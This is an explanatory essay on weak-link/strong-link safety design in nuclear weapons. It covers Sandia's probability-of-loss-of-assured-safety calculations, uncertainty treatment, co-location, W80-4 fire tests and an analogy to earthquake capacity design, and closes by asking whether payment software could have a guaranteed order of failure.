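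Here T is the absolute temperature, E is the energy needed to start the reaction, R is the gas constant and A is a constant specific to the reaction. The rate rises steeply with temperature, so months in a warm oven can age a material as much as years on a shelf. This works only if the heat speeds up the same reactions that occur in storage. A material chosen to melt early can't be aged as quickly, because the oven has to stay well below its melting point.

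Sampling can also miss rare flaws, because few complete weapons are available to test. Sandia National Laboratories lists 32 flight tests of inert weapon systems, across six families of weapon, in a summary of its recent work. Those tests show whether weapons work in flight, not how they behave in a fire, but they give an idea of how small a sample might be. A random sample of 32 would miss a flaw found in one part in ten only about 3 per cent of the time, but it would miss a flaw found in one part in a thousand about 97 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a change that affects most parts, as ageing often does when all of them contain the same material. It will probably miss a rare flaw in a single part, so designers depend on the factory to keep such flaws out.

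The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, but it shifts the engineers' problem from the course of an accident, which nobody can control, to the factory and the storage site, where people can measure things, keep records and correct mistakes.

### A part that is too strong

Engineers normally specify only the least that a part must withstand, but a weak link also needs an upper limit. A capacitor that survives temperatures fifty degrees higher than its designer intended would pass any ordinary quality inspection and might even make the weapon more reliable, but it could still be working when the strong links fail. A supplier's improved plastic could cause the same problem, as could ageing that made the material more resistant to heat. Replacing a blown fuse with one of a higher rating is a similar mistake, because the cable in the wall may then overheat before the fuse blows.

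Earthquake engineers deal with the same problem through capacity design, a method developed by New Zealand engineers in the late 1960s and the 1970s. In a severe earthquake, some part of a frame building will yield, or bend permanently, and the designers choose which part. If the beams yield at their ends, the building sways and is damaged but can remain standing. If the columns of one storey yield first, that storey may collapse under the floors above it. Designers therefore make the columns stronger than the beams. Some steel frames contain a short segment called a link for the same purpose. According to a guide to earthquake and wind forces from the ICC, which publishes model US building codes, the permanent deformation occurs mainly in the link, while the other members remain essentially elastic and spring back.

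It is not enough for the column to be stronger than the beam on paper. The steel in the beam may be better than its specification, and it hardens as it stretches. Concrete also gains strength with age. Designers therefore multiply the beam's calculated strength by an overstrength factor, φ₀, which is greater than 1, to obtain the greatest strength that the beam might have. They multiply the column's calculated strength by a factor φ, less than 1, to obtain a strength they can depend on. The column is strong enough if

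φ × S_column ≥ φ₀ × S_beam

Take a beam with a calculated strength of 100 in some unit, and let φ₀ be 1.4 and φ be 0.9. The beam might be as strong as 140, so the column needs a calculated strength of at least 156. A column of 120 looks safely stronger than the beam, yet it could fail first. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

The right margin depends partly on probability. Victorsson, Baker and Deierlein (2014), in *Reliability Considerations in the Seismic Capacity Design Requirements for Force-Controlled Components*, discuss how to set it for steel frames with diagonal braces, where the connections must hold while the braces give way. The strengths of both vary from one building to the next, so any affordable margin leaves some chance that the connections will fail first.

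For a weapon, designers likewise need to compare the highest temperature at which any weak link might still work with the lowest at which any strong link might let energy through. Comparing averages would be as misleading as comparing the calculated strengths of the beam and column. Weapon designers have the advantage that they can choose materials with very different failure temperatures, whereas a builder could not afford to make every column many times stronger than the beams.

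The builder has another advantage over the weapon designer, which is that a beam's failure limits the load on the columns. Once the beam has yielded, it cannot pass on much more force than its own strength, however violent the earthquake becomes. A fuse similarly protects the cable behind it by cutting off the current. A melted capacitor, however, does nothing to cool the strong links, which keep heating until the fire dies down or they fail.

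## Calculating whether the weak link fails first

Even when designers choose materials with very different failure temperatures, some weak links will last longer than average and some strong links will fail early. The two may also heat up at different rates. Designers therefore need to know how often the strong links would fail before the weak links in a given fire.

In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) presented a method, developed at Sandia, for calculating whether the weak link fails first. They describe the accident as "a race through time" between the two kinds of link. Mike Bohn had studied the problem before them with a program called P-RACE, and Helton has since extended the method with several co-authors.

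The result of the calculation is the probability of loss of assured safety, which is the chance that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the weapon. Since a detonation need not follow, the chance of one is lower. If energy can get in only through failed strong links, the probability of loss sets a ceiling on the probability of detonation in that fire. A designer who can show that the ceiling is below Walske's limit of one in a million does not have to argue about where stray current might go. (The vocabulary can mislead. Helton and colleagues call "weak link failure" an oxymoron, since the part has failed but has done its safety job.)

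### When a single link fails

A fire raises a link's temperature until the link can no longer withstand it. The temperature or pressure that the link can withstand may also change, falling as the fire continues. For example, a sealed part under rising pressure will burst at a lower pressure once heat has softened its walls. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes*, therefore let both quantities change with time. They write p(t) for the property that stresses the link, such as temperature or pressure, and q(t) for the value at which the link fails. The link fails when the rising p meets the falling q.

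Links of the same design differ slightly, and so do fires of the same kind. To represent this, Helton and colleagues multiply the stress by a random number α and the strength by another random number β, each of which is most likely to be about 1. The chance that the link has failed by time t is then

F(t) = P( α × p(t) ≥ β × q(t) )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a part starts at 20°C and warms by 30 degrees a minute, and that its failure temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 290 and 350°C. The part will fail after 9 to 11 minutes. In a weaker fire that warms it by 15 degrees a minute, it will fail after 18 to 22 minutes. F(t) depends on the fire as well as the part, so each calculation covers one specified fire.

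The formula compares stress and strength only at time t, so it works only if the stress never falls and the strength never rises. Suppose a strong link fails at 20 minutes, and by 40 minutes firefighters have cooled the weapon below the link's failure temperature. The formula would then count the ruined link as sound, making the weapon look safer than it is. Counting a permanently failed weak link as working would only make the weapon look less safe than it is. If the failure is permanent, an analyst can correct the formula by using the highest ratio of p to q so far instead of the current one, but this does not work for a weak link that recovers on cooling.

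The random multipliers also stay the same throughout a fire, so a fire that starts 5 per cent hotter than expected remains 5 per cent hotter to the end. The calculation therefore leaves out a change of wind halfway through unless the analyst builds it into p(t).

### Four definitions of loss

With one strong link and one weak link, loss means that the strong link fails first. With several links, what counts as loss depends on how many strong links must fail to let energy in and how many weak links must fail to disable the weapon. Helton and colleagues distinguish four cases, and the right-hand column of the table gives the arrangement of parts that each case fits.

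| Loss occurs when | Arrangement it fits |
|---|---|
| All strong links fail before any weak link | Energy must pass through every strong link in turn, and the failure of any one weak link disables the weapon |
| Any strong link fails before any weak link | Each strong link closes a separate way in, and the failure of any one weak link disables the weapon |
| All strong links fail before all weak links have failed | Energy must pass through every strong link in turn, and the weak links are duplicates, so the weapon can work until the last one fails |
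| Any strong link fails before all weak links have failed | Each strong link closes a separate way in, and the weak links are duplicates |

The first row applies to a weapon with two strong links in series and a weak link it cannot work without. The last two rows fit Sandia's definition of a weak link less well, because if two capacitors can each do the whole job, neither is detonation-critical by itself, and only the pair counts as a weak link.

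For the first row, the probability of loss by time t is

P(t) = Σ_k ∫₀ᵗ [ Π_(l≠k) F_S,l(τ) ] × [ Π_j (1 − F_W,j(τ)) ] dF_S,k(τ)

Here F_S,k is the chance that strong link number k has failed by a given time, and F_W,j is the same for weak link number j. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- dF_S,k(τ) is the chance that strong link k fails in a very short interval around time τ.
- The second bracket is the chance that every weak link still works at that moment.
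- The first bracket is the chance that all the other strong links have already failed, so that link k is the last barrier to go.
- The integral adds up these chances over every moment from the start of the fire to time t.
- The sum over k is there because any of the strong links might be the last to fail.

With one link of each kind, the first bracket and the sum disappear:

P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F_W(τ)) dF_S(τ)

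The formula assumes that the links fail independently, so Helton and colleagues warn that the random multipliers for different links must not be correlated. They also derive a separate formula for a weapon in which two groups of strong links rely on the same weak link. Loss through one group is then not independent of loss through the other, because a long-lasting weak link would make both more likely.

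A program can evaluate the integral by summing over small time steps, or it can simulate a million accidents with random failure times and count how many end in loss. In one example with three strong links and one weak link, the integral gave a probability of loss of 6.9 in 100,000, and two versions of the simulation gave 6.6 and 7.4. A million simulated accidents would include only about 70 losses, so chance alone would explain differences of this size. Helton and colleagues expect analysts to use the integral for the answer and the simulation as an independent check. The integral is faster, and if the probability were one in a million, the same simulation would produce only about one loss.

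### If every link were alike

Programs like these need test problems with known answers. Helton and colleagues create them by giving every link, weak or strong, the same distribution of failure times. This is unrealistic for a weapon, but it makes every order of failure equally likely, so the probability of loss is the fraction of possible orders that lead to loss.

One weak link (W) and two strong links (S) can fail in three orders: WSS, SWS and SSW. Both strong links fail before the weak link only in SSW, so the probability of loss under the first definition is 1/3. At least one strong link fails before the weak link in SWS and SSW, so the probability under the second is 2/3. The other two definitions give the same two probabilities, because "any" and "all" mean the same thing when there is only one weak link.

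Two weak links (W) and two strong links (S) can fail in six orders: WWSS, WSWS, WSSW, SWWS, SWSW and SSWW. Only in SSWW do both strong links fail before either weak link. Three of the six orders begin with a strong link, and three end with a weak link. In every order except WWSS, at least one strong link fails while a weak link still works. The same kind of counting gives the general formulas below for n_W weak links and n_S strong links.

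| Loss occurs when | General formula | One weak, two strong | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strong fail before any weak | n_W! × n_S! / (n_W + n_S)! | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Any strong fails before any weak | n_S / (n_W + n_S) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| All strong fail before all weak | n_W / (n_W + n_S) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Any strong fails before all weak | 1 − n_W! × n_S! / (n_W + n_S)! | 2/3 | 5/6 |

Comparing a program's results with these values can show how accurate the program is. Where the table gives 1/6, or about 0.1667, Helton and colleagues' integral gave 0.1618 with a thousand time steps and 0.1662 with ten thousand. One of their simulations, which deliberately oversampled some failure times, gave a probability of 1.017 where the right answer was 55/56, or about 0.98. They call the overall agreement "a strong indication, but not an absolute proof" that the method and the program are correct.

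The counting also shows that adding links helps little. One weak link and one strong link that are alike will fail in the wrong order half the time. A second strong link in the same path lowers that to 1/3, but a second strong link on a separate path raises it to 2/3. In the most favourable arrangement, the order is wrong only if all the strong links fail before any weak link. Even then, a weapon would need at least 23 links to bring the probability below one in a million, and all 23 would have to fail independently, which is unlikely for similar parts in the same fire. To make the order reliable, a designer needs weak links that fail clearly earlier than the strong links.

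### Ten minutes against sixteen

Take an invented fire in which the weak link fails after 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the strong link after 16 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. Assume that the two times are independent and follow normal distributions. The difference between them, t_S − t_W, then also follows a normal distribution. Its average is 6 minutes and its standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 minutes. The strong link fails first if the difference is below zero:

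P(t_S < t_W) = Φ(−6 / 2.24) ≈ 0.0036

Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The strong link would fail first in about one in 270 such fires, compared with one in two if the links were alike.

That is still worse than the one in a thousand that designers allow for a safety subsystem. If the strong link lasted 17 minutes on average, the probability would drop to about 0.0009. Halving both standard deviations would help far more, lowering the probability to about four in a hundred million with the averages left at 10 and 16 minutes. Strict control of materials can reduce variation between parts, but not between fires.

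Once the failure times are well apart, a second strong link in the same path becomes more useful. If it has the same distribution as the first, the chance that both fail before the weak link is about 0.00006, or one in 16,000. Squaring 0.0036 would give about one in 75,000, which is too optimistic because the two losses are not independent, even though the three failure times are. When the weak link lasts unusually long, both strong links have more time to fail before it. If the second strong link instead blocked a separate path, it would nearly double the probability of loss, to about 0.0072.

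Helton and colleagues also warn that an analyst might mistakenly multiply the chance that the strong link has failed when the fire ends by the chance that the weak link still works then. In this example, both links have almost certainly failed after 30 minutes, so that product is practically zero. It leaves out the fires in which the strong link failed first and the weak link followed a minute or two later. The integral includes these fires because the weapon was in the dangerous state until the weak link failed.

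### Margins and delays

The probability of losing safety does not show how close it came to being lost in the other fires. *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2018) defines three margins that do. The first is the time margin, t_S − t_W, which is how long after the weak link the strong link fails. The second is the temperature at which the strong link fails minus the temperature at which the weak link fails, or the same difference in pressure or some other property. The third is how much hotter the strong link is when it fails than it was when the weak link failed.

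Suppose, again using invented temperatures, that the weak link fails after 10 minutes, when it reaches 200°C. The strong link has reached 250°C by then and fails at 16 minutes, when it reaches 600°C. The time margin is 6 minutes, the second margin is 400 degrees and the third is 350 degrees. The second margin could be large even in a fire that heated the strong link so much faster that it failed first. The third margin avoids this problem because it measures how much hotter the strong link could still get before failing, once the weapon had become inoperable.

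For a weapon with one link of each kind, the chance that the time margin is no more than m minutes is

P(t_S − t_W ≤ m) = ∫ F_S(t + m) dF_W(t)

Setting m to zero gives the probability of loss. With several links, the same formula works if t_S is the time when energy can first get in and t_W is the time when the weapon becomes inoperable. In the example of 10 and 16 minutes, the chance of a margin below zero is 0.0036, and of a margin below two minutes about 0.037. An error of two minutes in the analyst's model of the fire could therefore increase the probability of loss about ten times.

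One possible source of such an error is the assumption that a link fails as soon as it reaches its failure temperature. A solid at its melting point needs more heat before it has melted. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007), in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, add a delay between reaching the failure temperature and actually failing. If the weak link takes d_W minutes and the strong link d_S, the probability of loss over the whole fire becomes

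P = ∫ [ 1 − F_W(τ + d_S − d_W) ] dF_S(τ)

where the two F functions now describe when each link reaches its failure temperature. Only the difference between the delays matters. If the weak link in the example reaches its melting point at 10 minutes on average but needs two more minutes to melt, while the strong link fails at once, the average gap shrinks from six minutes to four. The probability of loss rises from 0.0036 to 0.037. The same delay in the strong link alone would make the weapon safer.

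Helton and colleagues also let the delay depend on temperature, so a hotter part can fail sooner after reaching the critical value. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2022) treat a link as first reaching a "precursor condition", which leads to failure some time later. Delays matter most when a fire goes out early. If the weak link is half melted at that point, an analyst cannot add the rest of the delay and count it as failed. The original formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the stress never falls.

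### Random variation and ignorance

In the 10-and-16-minute example, the averages and standard deviations are known, but in practice analysts may not know them well. Helton and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of something that has a fixed value, such as how quickly heat passes between two compartments. They separate it from aleatory uncertainty, which is random variation between one weapon or accident and the next, such as small differences in manufacture or the wind on the day of the fire. Better measurements can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not random variation.

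Suppose engineers do not know whether the strong link's average failure time is 14, 16 or 18 minutes. The probability of loss is about 0.037 in the first case, 0.0036 in the second and 0.0002 in the third. If they think the three equally likely, they can average these probabilities and report about 0.014. But the strong link has only one true average failure time, and none of the three candidates gives a probability of 0.014. An official who saw only that figure would not learn that the design might be much better or much worse, or that measuring the strong link more carefully would show which.

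In their 2013 report, Helton and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a larger example, an invented system of sixteen compartments in a fire. They treat 40 quantities as poorly known, including the temperature of the fire, the rates of heat flow and the amount of random variation in each link. They choose 100 combinations of values for these quantities and calculate the probability of loss for each, which produces 100 curves. The spread of the curves shows how much the calculated probability depends on what the analysts do not know.

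They also tried moving uncertainty between random variation and ignorance. One of their arrangements has two strong links, and loss occurs only when both fail before the weak link. When they removed all random variation, so that every link had a single exact failure time in each case, the probability of loss was zero in all 100 cases. With several mixtures of random variation and ignorance, at least some of the 100 cases gave a probability above zero, and the values varied widely.

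The results were zero because the weak link failed in time in every combination, even though some of its 100 failure times were later than some of the strong links' failure times in other combinations. Every link fails late if heat spreads slowly through the system and early if it spreads quickly. Analysts therefore have to compare links within the same combination, because pairing a weak link that heated slowly with strong links that heated quickly would count losses that could not happen.

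The result also shows how much depends on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who treats a spread of failure temperatures as random variation assumes that weapons really differ by that much, so some weapon may combine a late weak link with early strong links. The analyst could instead treat the spread as ignorance, assuming that all the weapons fail at the same temperatures but nobody knows exactly what those are. The probability of loss can be zero under one assumption and not the other, even though the hardware is the same. Measuring many samples can help decide which assumption is right, because it shows how much the parts actually differ.

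### When the evidence gives only ranges

Engineers sometimes know too little even to list three possible averages. They may have only a few ranges of failure temperature from different tests or experts, with no information about which values within each range are more likely. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety in Weak Link/Strong Link Systems*, Helton, Brooks and Darby (2019) object to turning such ranges into an ordinary probability distribution, because that gives a probability to every tiny interval within the range. They call this "an extreme over representation of what is actually known".

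Their alternative is evidence theory, in which the analyst gives each range a weight as a whole, without dividing that weight within the range. The weights add up to 1. For any event, the analyst then calculates the belief, which is the total weight of the evidence that implies the event, and the plausibility, which is the total weight of the evidence compatible with it.

Helton and colleagues work through an invented example with one weak link and one strong link. They convert ranges of failure temperature into ranges of failure time. In the table, the weight of each range is in brackets, and each cell is the product of its row and column weights, which assumes that the evidence about one link is independent of the evidence about the other.

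| | Weak link fails at 15–28 min (0.5) | Weak link fails at 22–45 min (0.3) | Weak link fails at 36–65 min (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong link fails at 19–33 min (0.2)** | Loss possible, 0.10 | Loss possible, 0.06 | Loss certain, 0.04 |
| **Strong link fails at 24–46 min (0.3)** | Loss possible, 0.15 | Loss possible, 0.09 | Loss possible, 0.06 |
| **Strong link fails at 40–55 min (0.5)** | Loss impossible, 0.25 | Loss possible, 0.15 | Loss possible, 0.10 |

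In the top right cell, the strong link fails by 33 minutes at the latest and the weak link lasts until at least 36, so loss is certain. The belief in loss is therefore 0.04. Loss is impossible only in the bottom left cell, which has a weight of 0.25, so the plausibility of loss is 0.75. If the analyst assumed a distribution within each range and calculated an ordinary probability of loss, it would fall between 0.04 and 0.75. Where it fell between them would depend entirely on the assumed distributions.

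A result between 0.04 and 0.75 is still useful because it shows a designer that the evidence cannot support any precise claim about safety. The result is this wide because the ranges overlap heavily. If every range for the weak link ended before any range for the strong link began, both belief and plausibility would be zero, and nobody would need to know the shape of any distribution. This is the clearest argument for separating the ranges widely, though it still depends on whether the ranges are right. Weighting the ranges can also be awkward when they come from experts, and Helton and colleagues describe ranking experts as difficult and potentially risky.

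The 2019 report also relaxes the assumption that a link's temperature only rises. It uses the first time the link reaches each possible failure temperature. This suits a link that fails permanently.

### The ends of the distribution

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so in the 10-and-16-minute example it gives the strong link a tiny chance of failing before the fire starts. In the 2013 report, Helton and colleagues warn that such infinite tails usually include physically impossible values. They say they have seen serious errors in important analyses where the tails were not cut off.

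The 0.0036 probability that the strong link fails first comes entirely from the tails of the two distributions. A weak link within two standard deviations of its average has failed by 12 minutes, and a strong link within two standard deviations of its average lasts at least 12 minutes. The strong link can therefore fail first only if an unusual part or fire puts at least one of the two links more than two standard deviations from its average. An analyst who cut both distributions off at two standard deviations would get a probability of zero.

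Cutting off the tails of a distribution is right when physics rules those values out, but it can also remove real dangers. Helton and colleagues cut off the lowest and highest 1 per cent of each normal distribution in their illustrations, which does no harm because the system is invented. For a real weapon, chances of one in a million matter, and 1 per cent is ten thousand times larger than that. A part made from the wrong batch of plastic might fall in the portion the analyst removed.

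A few dozen tests can easily miss the rare weak links that last unusually long, so an engineer who cuts off the distribution of failure times at 12 minutes needs a physical reason why no weak link could last longer in that fire.

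## When weak and strong links do not meet the same stress

A weak link made of the right material can still fail too late if heat is slow to reach it. Suppose a weapon comes to rest with burning fuel along one side. A strong link on that side might soften while the weak link, a capacitor on the far side, is only warm. The capacitor fails at a lower temperature, but it will reliably fail first only if the two parts heat up at similar rates.

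The rates do not have to be equal. If both parts start at the same temperature T₀ and warm steadily, the weak link at r_W degrees a minute and the strong link at r_S, the weak link fails first when

r_S / r_W < (T_S − T₀) / (T_W − T₀)

T_W and T_S are the temperatures at which the weak and strong links fail. With the invented values of 200°C and 600°C, and a start at 20°C, the right-hand side is 580/180, or about 3.2. The strong link would have to warm more than about 3.2 times as fast as the weak link to fail first. If the weak link failed at 100°C instead, the ratio would rise to 7.25. Designers cannot set the weak link's failure temperature much lower than that, because the weapon has to keep working in hot weather. The Department of Defense handbook gives 155°F (68°C) as an example of the top of the normal range.

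### Putting the links side by side

Designers can also make the heating more even through co-location, which means putting the weak links in the same place as the safety devices. Plummer and Greenwood describe this as the ideal, because both then meet the same conditions, and the official handbook also recommends it. A fire that reaches one part will usually reach its neighbour soon afterwards.

Co-location also changes the probability of the wrong order. In the invented fire where the weak link fails after 10 minutes on average and the strong link after 16, that probability was 0.0036, on the assumption that the two times were independent. But neighbouring parts share a fire. A fierce one shortens both times and a feeble one lengthens both, so the times are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

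√(σ_W² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Wσ_S)

where σ_W and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two failure times, 1 minute and 2 minutes. With ρ = 0.8, the result falls from 2.24 minutes to 1.34. The probability of the wrong order becomes Φ(−6/1.34), or about 4 in a million. The parts themselves are no better than before, but when the weak link lasts unusually long, the strong link usually does too.

Uneven heating can make the strong link more likely to fail first. If the fire heats the strong link more than the weak link, so that the average gap between their failure times shrinks to 2 minutes, and the times are uncorrelated, the probability rises to Φ(−2/2.24), or about 0.19. The correlation can even be negative if whatever speeds up the heating of one part slows the heating of the other, as wind could for parts on opposite sides of a weapon. Sandia LabNews (2016), the laboratory's newspaper, notes that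 even a light wind can tilt an outdoor fire significantly.

| Correlation between failure times | Average gap of 6 minutes | Average gap of 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000004 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0036 | 0.19 |
| −0.8 | 0.018 | 0.24 |

The smallest of these figures depends on the far tails of the normal distribution, so its exact value means little. Comparing the figures is more useful for showing that a strong correlation does not make a design safe if its average gap is too small, and that a few uneven fires can add more risk than many even ones. If 99 fires in 100 had the 4-in-a-million risk and the other had the 0.19 risk, the overall probability would be about 0.0019, nearly all of it from the one uneven fire.

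Shared heating is a drawback for two strong links, because designers want them to fail independently. Plummer and Greenwood would also like each strong link to have its own weak link, of a different kind from the other's, so that one long-lasting weak link could not undermine both. They say designers do not always manage this, because space is limited and not every kind of weak link is acceptable.

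### How the arrangement changed

In the first generation of strong links, from the early 1970s, designers treated the firing system's capacitor as the weak link for heat. Plummer and Greenwood state that the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and that a local hot spot could damage a strong link before the capacitor had failed permanently. They do not estimate how likely this was. Some early weapons therefore had a suitable weak link but no guarantee that it would fail first in every fire.

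The second generation followed in the early 1980s and included two new arrangements. In one, the weak link is the small explosive pellet inside the strong link at the detonator, so the two are almost as close together as they can be. Engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, developed this device mainly because a strong link at the detonator would still be in place if a severe crash separated the firing system from the explosive and exposed the cables between them.

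The other arrangement put two magnetic strong links in the middle of the firing system and kept the capacitor as the weak link. Plummer and Greenwood do not give the distance between the strong links and the capacitor, so their paper does not show how much this design reduced the problem of hot spots.

Weaver expects the weak and strong links in refurbished weapons to be "much more sophisticated and foolproof" than the first generation. The W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new air-launched cruise missile, has one strong link at the detonators and another in the firing system. Sandia National Laboratories' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026) reports that the first production units of both strong links were finished early, but does not describe the weak links.

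### Fire

Fire is the best-documented case. Weak links that fail under heat are standard, and Plummer and Greenwood identify one in each generation of hardware they describe. Heat suits the principle because it passes through an intact steel barrier, so it can destroy the weak link before isolation is lost.

Fires also differ in how long they burn. Modern aircraft contain a lot of carbon-based composite material, which burns as well as the fuel. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *New Predictive Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons in Composite Fires* (2019), composite fires are usually less intense than fuel fires but last much longer, which could make safety margins harder to understand. The brief does not explain why. A slow fire should even out temperatures inside the weapon, which favours the weak link. But damage can depend on time as well as temperature, as it did when Sandia's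 engineers charred plastic insulation. A part that survives a certain temperature for ten minutes may not survive it for five hours, so failure temperatures from short tests may not apply to long fires.

Sandia's engineers checked their computer models of composite fires against measurements the insurer FM Global had made of a burning wall. According to the brief, parts of the models still predicted poorly.

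### Crushing and impact

The Department of Defense handbook asserts that any force strong enough to get past the strong link will rupture the weak link, leaving the electrical system "frozen" in a safe condition. It gives no example of a part that behaves this way and no test results. Weaver says only that the approach encourages weak links that respond to impact and crushing. All the weak links that Plummer and Greenwood name respond to heat. The open literature therefore does not show how many weapons have a mechanical weak link, or how well one would work.

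Crushing is also a harder problem than fire. Heat spreads from one part to its neighbours, but a force acts at a particular place and in a particular direction. A falling engine can crush one link and leave the other untouched, so placing weak and strong links side by side helps less. In an earthquake-resistant building, by contrast, the beams and columns are joined, so the load passes through both.

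There is also no mechanical property as convenient as a melting point. Tensile strength is a property of the material, but the force that breaks a finished part also depends on its shape, its mounting and the direction of the blow. The part must also survive normal conditions, which in the handbook's examples include a launch force of ten times gravity and the shock when a container drops two inches.

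If a weapon has no weak link for crushing, its safety in a crash without fire depends on isolation. The strong links have to jam shut, and the barrier has to stay whole or at least keep out energy of the right form to set off the weapon. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sled track simulates high-speed accident in B61-12 test* describes a crash test of a bomb using a rocket sled. In it, a team member says that Sandia had data from past tests, but that conditions had changed a great deal since then.

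### Electricity

The fallen power line in Wolfgang's example leaves the weak link intact. Plummer and Greenwood describe no weak link designed to fail under electrical stress, and it is hard to see how one could work. The weak link is inside the exclusion region, and Weaver describes the barrier around that region as a complete Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps electrical energy out. Stray current would have to get through the barrier before it could destroy a part inside, and by then the region would no longer be isolated.

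A fuse outside the barrier could blow in time, but current might bypass it, so the fuse would not be detonation-critical. For electricity, designers have to rely on isolation and incompatibility. Plummer and Greenwood explain that engineers developed the magnetic strong links of the 1980s, for example, to stop any substantial energy from crossing an open switch under extreme conditions, which strengthens the strong link without changing the weak link.

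Lightning is the most powerful natural test of this protection. Sandia National Laboratories published a photograph of a simulated lightning strike on a W80-4 test unit during qualification testing, but gives no results with it.

### Stresses in the worst order

A weak link for heat works best when heat comes first. When a fuel fire accompanies the fallen power line, Wolfgang credits the weak link with keeping the risk within one in a million. If suitable current were always present, even the hypothetical design with a 4-in-a-million chance that its links fail in the wrong order would exceed that limit.

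Suppose an impact tears the barrier open and a fire starts five minutes later. If the fire takes ten minutes to melt the capacitor, the weak link keeps working for fifteen minutes after isolation is lost. Assured safety is lost despite the difference between the two melting points, because the barrier failed from impact and the capacitor from heat.

Stresses can also add to each other. A blow might leave a strong link shut but strip away insulation or weaken its metal, so that the link fails after an average of 12 minutes in the fire that follows, instead of 16. The average gap between the weak link's failure and the strong link's is then 2 minutes, and if the two failure times are uncorrelated, the probability of the wrong order is again 0.19. Separate crash and fire tests could miss this, since undamaged parts might pass both.

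If each occurs at most once, heat, impact and electricity can form 15 sequences, made up of 3 with one stress, 6 with two and 6 with all three. With five levels of severity for each stress, there are 915 cases, without counting differences in where on the weapon each stress falls or how long it lasts. Cold would add many more, and the Indiana fire of 1964 showed that cold followed by heat can happen.

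Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to study. For the B61-12 bomb, Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear weapons engineering* describes a project on "credible combinations of abnormal environments". Project staff combined expert judgement with data in a probabilistic model to find sequences of events that could lead to an accidental detonation. They planned to use the results to decide where to focus experiments and simulations. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it brings back some of the guesswork that the safety principles were meant to avoid. A weak link for heat protects against fires that nobody imagined, but not against an unimagined sequence in which the barrier breaks before the heat arrives.

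### The W80-4 fire tests

The most recent fire tests with a detailed public account are two on the W80-4, described in ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore, Sandia complete second temperature test of W80-4 warhead* (2023). In the summer of 2022, engineers heated a test unit at an intermediate rate in an enclosed facility at Livermore's test site. On 5 April 2023, they heated another quickly by surrounding it with burning fuel at a Sandia facility in New Mexico. The second test was Livermore's first of a complete system in an engulfing fuel fire for more than thirty years.

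Fast heating creates large temperature differences between the outside and the inside of a weapon, while slower heating gives them time to even out, so the two rates test different conditions. The laboratories wanted data to check their computer models of the warhead. A Livermore engineer said the data showed that the warhead would respond safely and predictably in some of the most extreme credible accidents. The published account gives no temperatures or failure times, so outsiders cannot tell how large the margin between the weak and strong links was.

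Engineers would learn little from one fire test scored only as pass or fail. The invented design with a 0.19 chance of the wrong order would pass a single test about four times in five, and would pass two independent tests about two times in three. Engineers can learn much more by recording the temperatures of both links throughout the fire, because they can then see whether one warms much faster than the other and whether their model predicted it.

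The model must then predict the effects of fires that nobody has tested. An engulfing fire is severe, but it heats the weapon from all sides. The hot spots that worried Plummer and Greenwood come from local heating, which could be more likely to make the links fail in the wrong order, even in a smaller fire. Agreement with the 2023 test is good evidence that the model handles heat flow through the warhead, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a one-sided fire after a crash has bent the case and displaced the parts.

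In 2023 the laboratories planned two more tests of this kind but did not announce where or when. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) later reported an engineering test of the full W80-4 system over a simulated lifetime, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported flight tests and a first production unit due in September 2027. Neither account mentions another fire test. Sandia reported in its 2026 summary that 15 ground-test activities on the complete system, some in abnormal environments, supplied all the evidence needed for the final design review. The summary does not separate fire from other stresses or give the results.

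Sandia is using the same combination of testing and modelling for the vehicle that will carry weapons by road. Lee (2026), in *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes*, reports that in the second and last full-scale crash test, engineers used rockets to drive a prototype loaded with mock weapons into a barrier. The team will use the data to simulate many other crashes, including types of impact that the two tests did not cover.

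## Whether ordinary software can have a guaranteed order of failure

Nuclear weapons show that engineers can arrange for one part to fail before another, at least in a fire. To do the same in another kind of system, they would need a part that meets five conditions:

- **Necessary:** The harm cannot happen without the part, and nothing in the accident can take its place.
- **Permanent:** Once the part has failed, nothing in the accident can restore it.
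- **Predictable:** The failure follows from a known property that engineers can measure and test.
- **Earlier:** The part fails before the barrier does.
- **Same stress:** Whatever could break the barrier also acts on the part.

The shared stress is what lets engineers rely on the order in accidents nobody has tested.

### Testing the conditions on a payment program

Suppose a bank's computer runs a module that sends payments and a separate check that blocks any large payment a manager has not approved. The harm is a large unapproved payment, and the check is the barrier. A weak link would be something every payment needs that permanently stops working before the check can fail.

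The payment module may not be necessary, because another program can often do the same job if it can reach the same data. The computer may well have an older version of the module on its disk, whereas a fire will not build a replacement for a weapon's capacitor. A better candidate for the weak link is a secret number, called a key, that the bank's computer uses to sign each payment. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so no accident will produce the right one.

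Making software fail permanently, as a weapon's weak link must, is harder because engineers build most software to recover. Operating systems often restart a crashed program within seconds, and users can restore a deleted file from a backup. Copies are also easy to make and work exactly as well as the original.

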